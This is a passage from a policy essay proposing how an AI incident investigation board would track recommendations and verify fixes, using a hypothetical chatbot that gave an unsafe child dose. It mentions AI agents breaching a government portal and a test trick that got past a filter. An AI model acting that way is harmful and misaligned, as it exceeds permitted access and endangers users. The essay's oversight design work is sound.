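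| Proposal | Who investigates | What qualifies | Must developers make the change? | Who checks that it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | A new independent agency | "Significant" incidents, still to be defined | Only if a regulator adopts it as a rule | Not specified |
| Ortega | A government agency | Anything that weakens a claim in the security case | Yes | New tests before release, but no check on the fix in use |
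| Utah proposal | The state office, with developers and experts | Harm from generative AI | No | None mentioned |
| The Future Society | Regulators, drawing on a national database | Severe incidents; near misses voluntarily | Depends on the law | Periodic outside "health checks" of high-risk systems |
| Markey's bill | A new federal board | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | Apparently not | None mentioned |

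The health checks come closest to verifying fixes, but they would cover a system's general condition, so an inspector could pass a chatbot without asking about the fault that caused a publicized incident.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a version of the NTSB for software, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. The board completed three reviews, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026).

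The last of these, published in April 2024, concerned a China-linked group that had broken into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023 of how the attackers got the digital key they used, and had left it uncorrected until March 2024. The company had told the board by November that the explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. This is good evidence for having an outsider read postmortems, even one with no power to punish.

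The follow-up was much weaker. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and was acting on all 16 of the 25 recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft later published progress reports on its security work. The board seems to have had no public procedure for rating such replies, so the best record of whether Microsoft followed the recommendations comes from Microsoft itself.

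The board soon lost the chance to develop one. On 20 January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members during their review of Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the acting homeland security secretary, who cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". In 2023 DHS had proposed putting the board into law with *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, but Congress never passed it, so an official could dismiss the members with a memo. Abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress because it exists by statute.

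Three other weaknesses matter for an AI board. The members couldn't subpoena anyone or choose their own cases, which only the president or one of two homeland security officials could assign. Some members also worked for private companies that might compete with the company under review. In 2025 the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee complained that the board wasn't accountable for conflicts of interest, and asked for a review of its structure before anyone revived it. The same complaint would apply to an AI board staffed by people on leave from rival laboratories.

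The board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, the FAA's network and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed within six days. Each organisation explained its own failure. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, calls such explanations self-serving, "while perhaps accurate", and argues that an independent board should examine them.

Days later, two House members, one from each party, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Unlike Markey's board, which would be independent, this one would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which also managed and funded the old board, according to MeriTalk. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats have signalled plans to investigate AI companies and press for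 new rules, while Republicans complain that officials aren't enforcing existing laws.

### Who investigates

A new board has the best claim to independence, because it can criticise regulators as well as companies. Markey's bill would have the Senate confirm the members for five-year terms and allow no more than three from one party. These are useful protections, but a new board would need years to build expertise and might not survive a change of government.

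An existing regulator could start sooner. NHTSA already investigates driverless cars, and the EU's AI Office already receives root cause analyses. But the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes of an incident. Utah's office, for example, might have to investigate harm caused by a product that it had exempted from a rule meant to prevent that harm.

Contracted evaluators already have the necessary skills. Companies let outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research test their systems, but Johnson points out that the companies control the scope, terms and timing. Licensing evaluators would help, and a draft bill that Cybersecurity Dive describes would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed auditor. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would still have a reason to keep the developer happy.

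A small permanent board that hires evaluators itself is probably the most promising arrangement. The board would decide what the evaluators examine and would own the results, and it wouldn't need to employ a specialist in every kind of AI.

### Which incidents qualify

Ortega's definition is useful because it requires the developer to state in advance what its model should not do, which makes many near misses reportable without an argument about how bad they might have been. Nuclear regulators work in a similar way. In 2024, an American power plant had to report that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

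Ortega concedes that a developer could reduce its reporting by claiming as little as possible, which is the main drawback. He suggests that officials review the cases before release. A second drawback is the narrow scope. Neither Ortega's agency nor Markey's board would look at the chatbot that named a dangerous painkiller dose for a toddler, because it does not threaten an electricity grid.

A public record needs a low threshold for reports and a much higher one for investigations. Reports from users are essential even if developers monitor their systems well. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of them. The board could investigate a few dozen cases a year, choosing those that did serious harm, nearly did, or recurred.

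Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many. For tracking fixes, one entry with a running count makes sense. If 400 parents got the same dangerous dose, separate entries would hide the pattern, but the record still needs to show how many parents were affected.

### Access to logs and old versions

The review board's lack of subpoena power would matter even more in AI, because outsiders can seldom reconstruct an incident without the developer's records. Ortega proposes giving investigators the complete inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and some access to its internal workings. Dixon and Frase suggest a version of the flight recorder that would save a snapshot of the model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets, which is another reason for investigators to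 work on the developer's premises.

Developers have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said the company didn't tell his government until 10 September. A company that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have lost them before learning of the breach. Keeping agents' logs for a year would be reasonable, with shorter periods for private chats that nobody has reported.

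Developers should also keep every released version in working order, with its system prompt, filters and settings, for perhaps two years. This partly answers the objection that models change faster than investigations finish. Issuing urgent recommendations before the full report, as the NTSB did with the Otter's lock ring, would also help. An AI board could also direct its later recommendations at training and release practices, which tend to outlast any one model.

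### Whether recommendations bind, and who must reply

Under Ortega's scheme, developers would have to carry out whatever the agency recommended. He has a good argument, since Tesla didn't reply to transport recommendations and railways took half a century to act on one for automatic braking. AI developers could release dozens of models in a fraction of that time.

But binding recommendations turn the investigator into a regulator. It would have to weigh costs and defend its orders in court, and it would hesitate to recommend anything it couldn't prove. It would also find it harder to admit mistakes, and companies would have to obey a harmful order until it admitted the error. Ortega says the required changes should be proportionate to the threat but doesn't say how to judge that.

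A better division would let companies refuse a recommendation but require them to answer it and to submit the system for testing either way. A regulator could make the change compulsory if the refusal looked unreasonable. Emergencies need separate powers. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, announces a July 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Such an order might stop an incident in progress, but it wouldn't remove the cause.

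The usual 90 days for a reply is too long for products that change monthly. A deadline of 30 days, or seven for urgent recommendations, would be demanding but feasible, because the company would only have to say what it planned to do and by when. The board should then have 30 days to respond. Retraining could take longer, on a public timetable that the company proposed.

Some failures call for recommendations to more than one party. A clinic's chatbot, for example, may combine one company's model, another's software and the clinic's own instructions. The Future Society's report notes that confidentiality clauses often stop these parties from seeing one another's data, so each can plausibly blame the others. A board with subpoena power could investigate all three, send each a recommendation about the part it controls, and track each reply separately, as the NTSB did with Tesla and five other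 carmakers.

This works less well for models whose weights anyone can download. The original developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall copies already downloaded. Ortega suggests that whoever hosts such a model might have to report incidents. Hosts could also receive recommendations. Even then, many copies would remain out of reach. The record should show that gap and not credit the developer with closing it.

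### Verifying the effect

The NTSB usually closes a safety recommendation once the recipient has acted on it. An AI record should add a later stage for testing whether the fix worked, because testing a chatbot thousands of times is easier than waiting to see whether another aircraft crashes. The scheme below keeps most of the distinctions in the transport statuses.

| Status | When it applies |
|---|---|
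| Awaiting reply | The board has issued the recommendation and the deadline has not passed |
| No reply | The deadline has passed |
| Action planned | The company has promised the change, or an adequate alternative, by a stated date |
| Disputed | The company refuses, or the board considers its plan inadequate |
| Action taken | The board has seen evidence of the change, but nobody independent has measured its effect |
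| Effect verified | An outside test and monitoring of real use show that a named version meets the target |
| Reopened: recurrence | The failure has returned, or exceeds the agreed rate |
| Reopened: new model | Another model has replaced the version that passed |
| Withdrawn | The board accepts that its recommendation was mistaken |
| Retired | The company has withdrawn the system without replacing it |

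Once a file was marked "Effect verified", the company would owe nothing more unless one of the two reopening conditions occurred. This would give it the end point that addressees reasonably want. Reopening would be automatic, because if the board had to vote on it, a busy or friendly board could let an old verdict stand for a model that nobody had tested.

The record should define "recurrence" separately for each recommendation. One more agent breaking into a government network should be enough to reopen a file. A chatbot that answers 100,000 questions about children's medicines a month and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong will give about ten dangerous answers a month, even though it is well within a target of one in 1,000. Its file should reopen when the rate rises above the target or when someone is seriously hurt.

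Changes to the product around a model can also undo a fix. In 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code worse without changing the model's name. A major change to the prompt, filters or default settings should therefore count as a new model if it affects the part the company fixed.

Frequent reopening is less expensive than it sounds because much of the work is repetitive. A developer with 40 verified fixes and six new models a year would need 240 retests. At 3,000 questions each, the retests would require 720,000 answers, a trivial number for a large chatbot company. Grading the answers would cost more than generating them, but another model could do most of it while people checked a sample.

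The board would also need to set the pass mark carefully. If it required zero failures in 3,000 questions, a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time by chance. A model that narrowly fails should therefore get a second, larger test with new questions.

Companies would try to get files to "effect verified" with as little work as possible. Using test questions the companies haven't seen, and having the board define the class of failures in the recommendation, would block the obvious shortcuts. The board should also publish how many files are in each status and how long they have been there, since a single success rate would hide the disputed ones.

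### A sample entry

The entry below continues the painkiller example, with invented details. A companion entry, AI-27-14, would cover the developer's failure to test children's doses before release.

| Field | Recommendation AI-27-15 |
|---|---|
| Incident | On 4 March 2027 the chatbot named a dangerous painkiller dose for a toddler. On 11 March, after the developer had added a line to the system prompt, it gave another user the same dose. Neither child took it. |
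| Class of failure | Any answer that names a dose above the packet limit for a child, in any wording or language |
| Finding | In a replay of 2,000 questions, version 3.1 gave 46 dangerous answers (2.3%), mostly when the question gave a weight and no age. |
| Cause | Training favoured full, confident answers over a referral to a pharmacist. A copy retrained without that reward gave four dangerous answers (0.2%). |
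| Recommendation | 1 June 2027: change the training so that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, without making the chatbot refuse questions about overdoses. |
| Reply | 24 June: the developer agrees and promises a new version by 30 September. 15 July: the board accepts the plan. |
| Action | 20 September: version 3.2, trained with a changed reward, replaces 3.1. |
| Outside test | 18 October: version 3.2 gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 unseen questions. It answers overdose questions as well as 3.1 did. |
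| Real use | November to January: a random sample of 6,000 relevant conversations contains one dangerous answer, so the true rate is probably below 0.8 in 1,000. |
| Status history | Awaiting reply, 1 June 2027; action planned, 15 July; action taken, 20 September; effect verified for version 3.2, 7 February 2028; reopened: new model, 2 May 2028 |
| Latest result | 9 May 2028: version 4 gives 12 dangerous answers to 3,000 unseen questions. The developer sends medicine questions back to version 3.2 while it retrains. |

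Version 4 had passed the developer's release test, but the test's questions all came at the start of a conversation, and the 12 failures came late in long conversations. Without the automatic reopening, the problem would still have been listed as solved in the public record.

Separate dates address another problem that Sidhu and colleagues raise. The European Commission's reporting template has an entry for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term, so one company might give the day it changed the system and another the day the harm stopped. The record here gives one date for the change and another, four and a half months later, for the evidence that it worked.

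### What to publish

Publishing everything at once would sometimes help attackers. In Ortega's example, the tests contain the trick that got past the filter, so anyone who read them could use it. The board could immediately publish that a recommendation existed, who had received it, and its status, but hold back the technical details until an outsider had verified the fix. It would need to set a final date for publishing those details, because otherwise a company could keep its failure secret by never repairing it. Security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing it, though a flaw in a model's training may take longer to fix. Test questions should stay private as long as evaluators use them.

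Lawsuits are harder to deal with. Markey's board would not assign legal fault or liability, which should make engineers more willing to talk. But a finding that training caused a dangerous answer is useful to an injured child's lawyer even if it doesn't mention fault.

The law could keep an entry's interviews and the board's analysis of causes out of court, much as it does with NTSB reports. Both sides in a lawsuit could still use the original logs, the dates, the test results and any company statement that it had finished a fix. Some companies would still say less than they knew, but the board could rely less on their candour because it could subpoena records and run its own tests on the model.

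The Utah proposal depends on companies pledging to publish, which may be realistic where the state can offer something in return, such as an exemption from its rules. Elsewhere, the companies with the worst incidents would be the least likely to volunteer.

### Who pays

Taxpayers fund the NTSB, which keeps it independent of airlines and manufacturers. But the Cyber Safety Review Board ended when the government dismissed its members in the name of saving money, and a taxpayer-funded AI board would run the same risk. A levy on large developers would be harder to cut, provided the law fixed the amount, sent the money to the board, and didn't let companies choose their investigator.

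The levy could be small. If the board cost $50 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million. For a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the FRONTIER Act's minimum for compulsory audits, that is about 0.3% of annual AI spending.

Small developers would find the same duties harder to meet. Keeping old models running, answering within 30 days and arranging outside tests might take up much of a ten-person company's time. Exempting them completely would be a mistake, because a small company's medical chatbot can hurt a child as badly as a large one's. The board could pay for their tests and let them reuse question sets written for earlier cases. It could also address the recommendation to the supplier of the underlying model when the fault lay in that model, as it often would.

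Some of this could begin without a new agency. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have a federal standards institute run a voluntary programme to collect and track AI flaws. An existing catalogue could also add fields for a company's promised fix, the promised date and any published test. Volunteers could fill in the first entries from public postmortems and ask the companies for the rest. They couldn't compel an answer, but they could record when they asked and whether the company replied.
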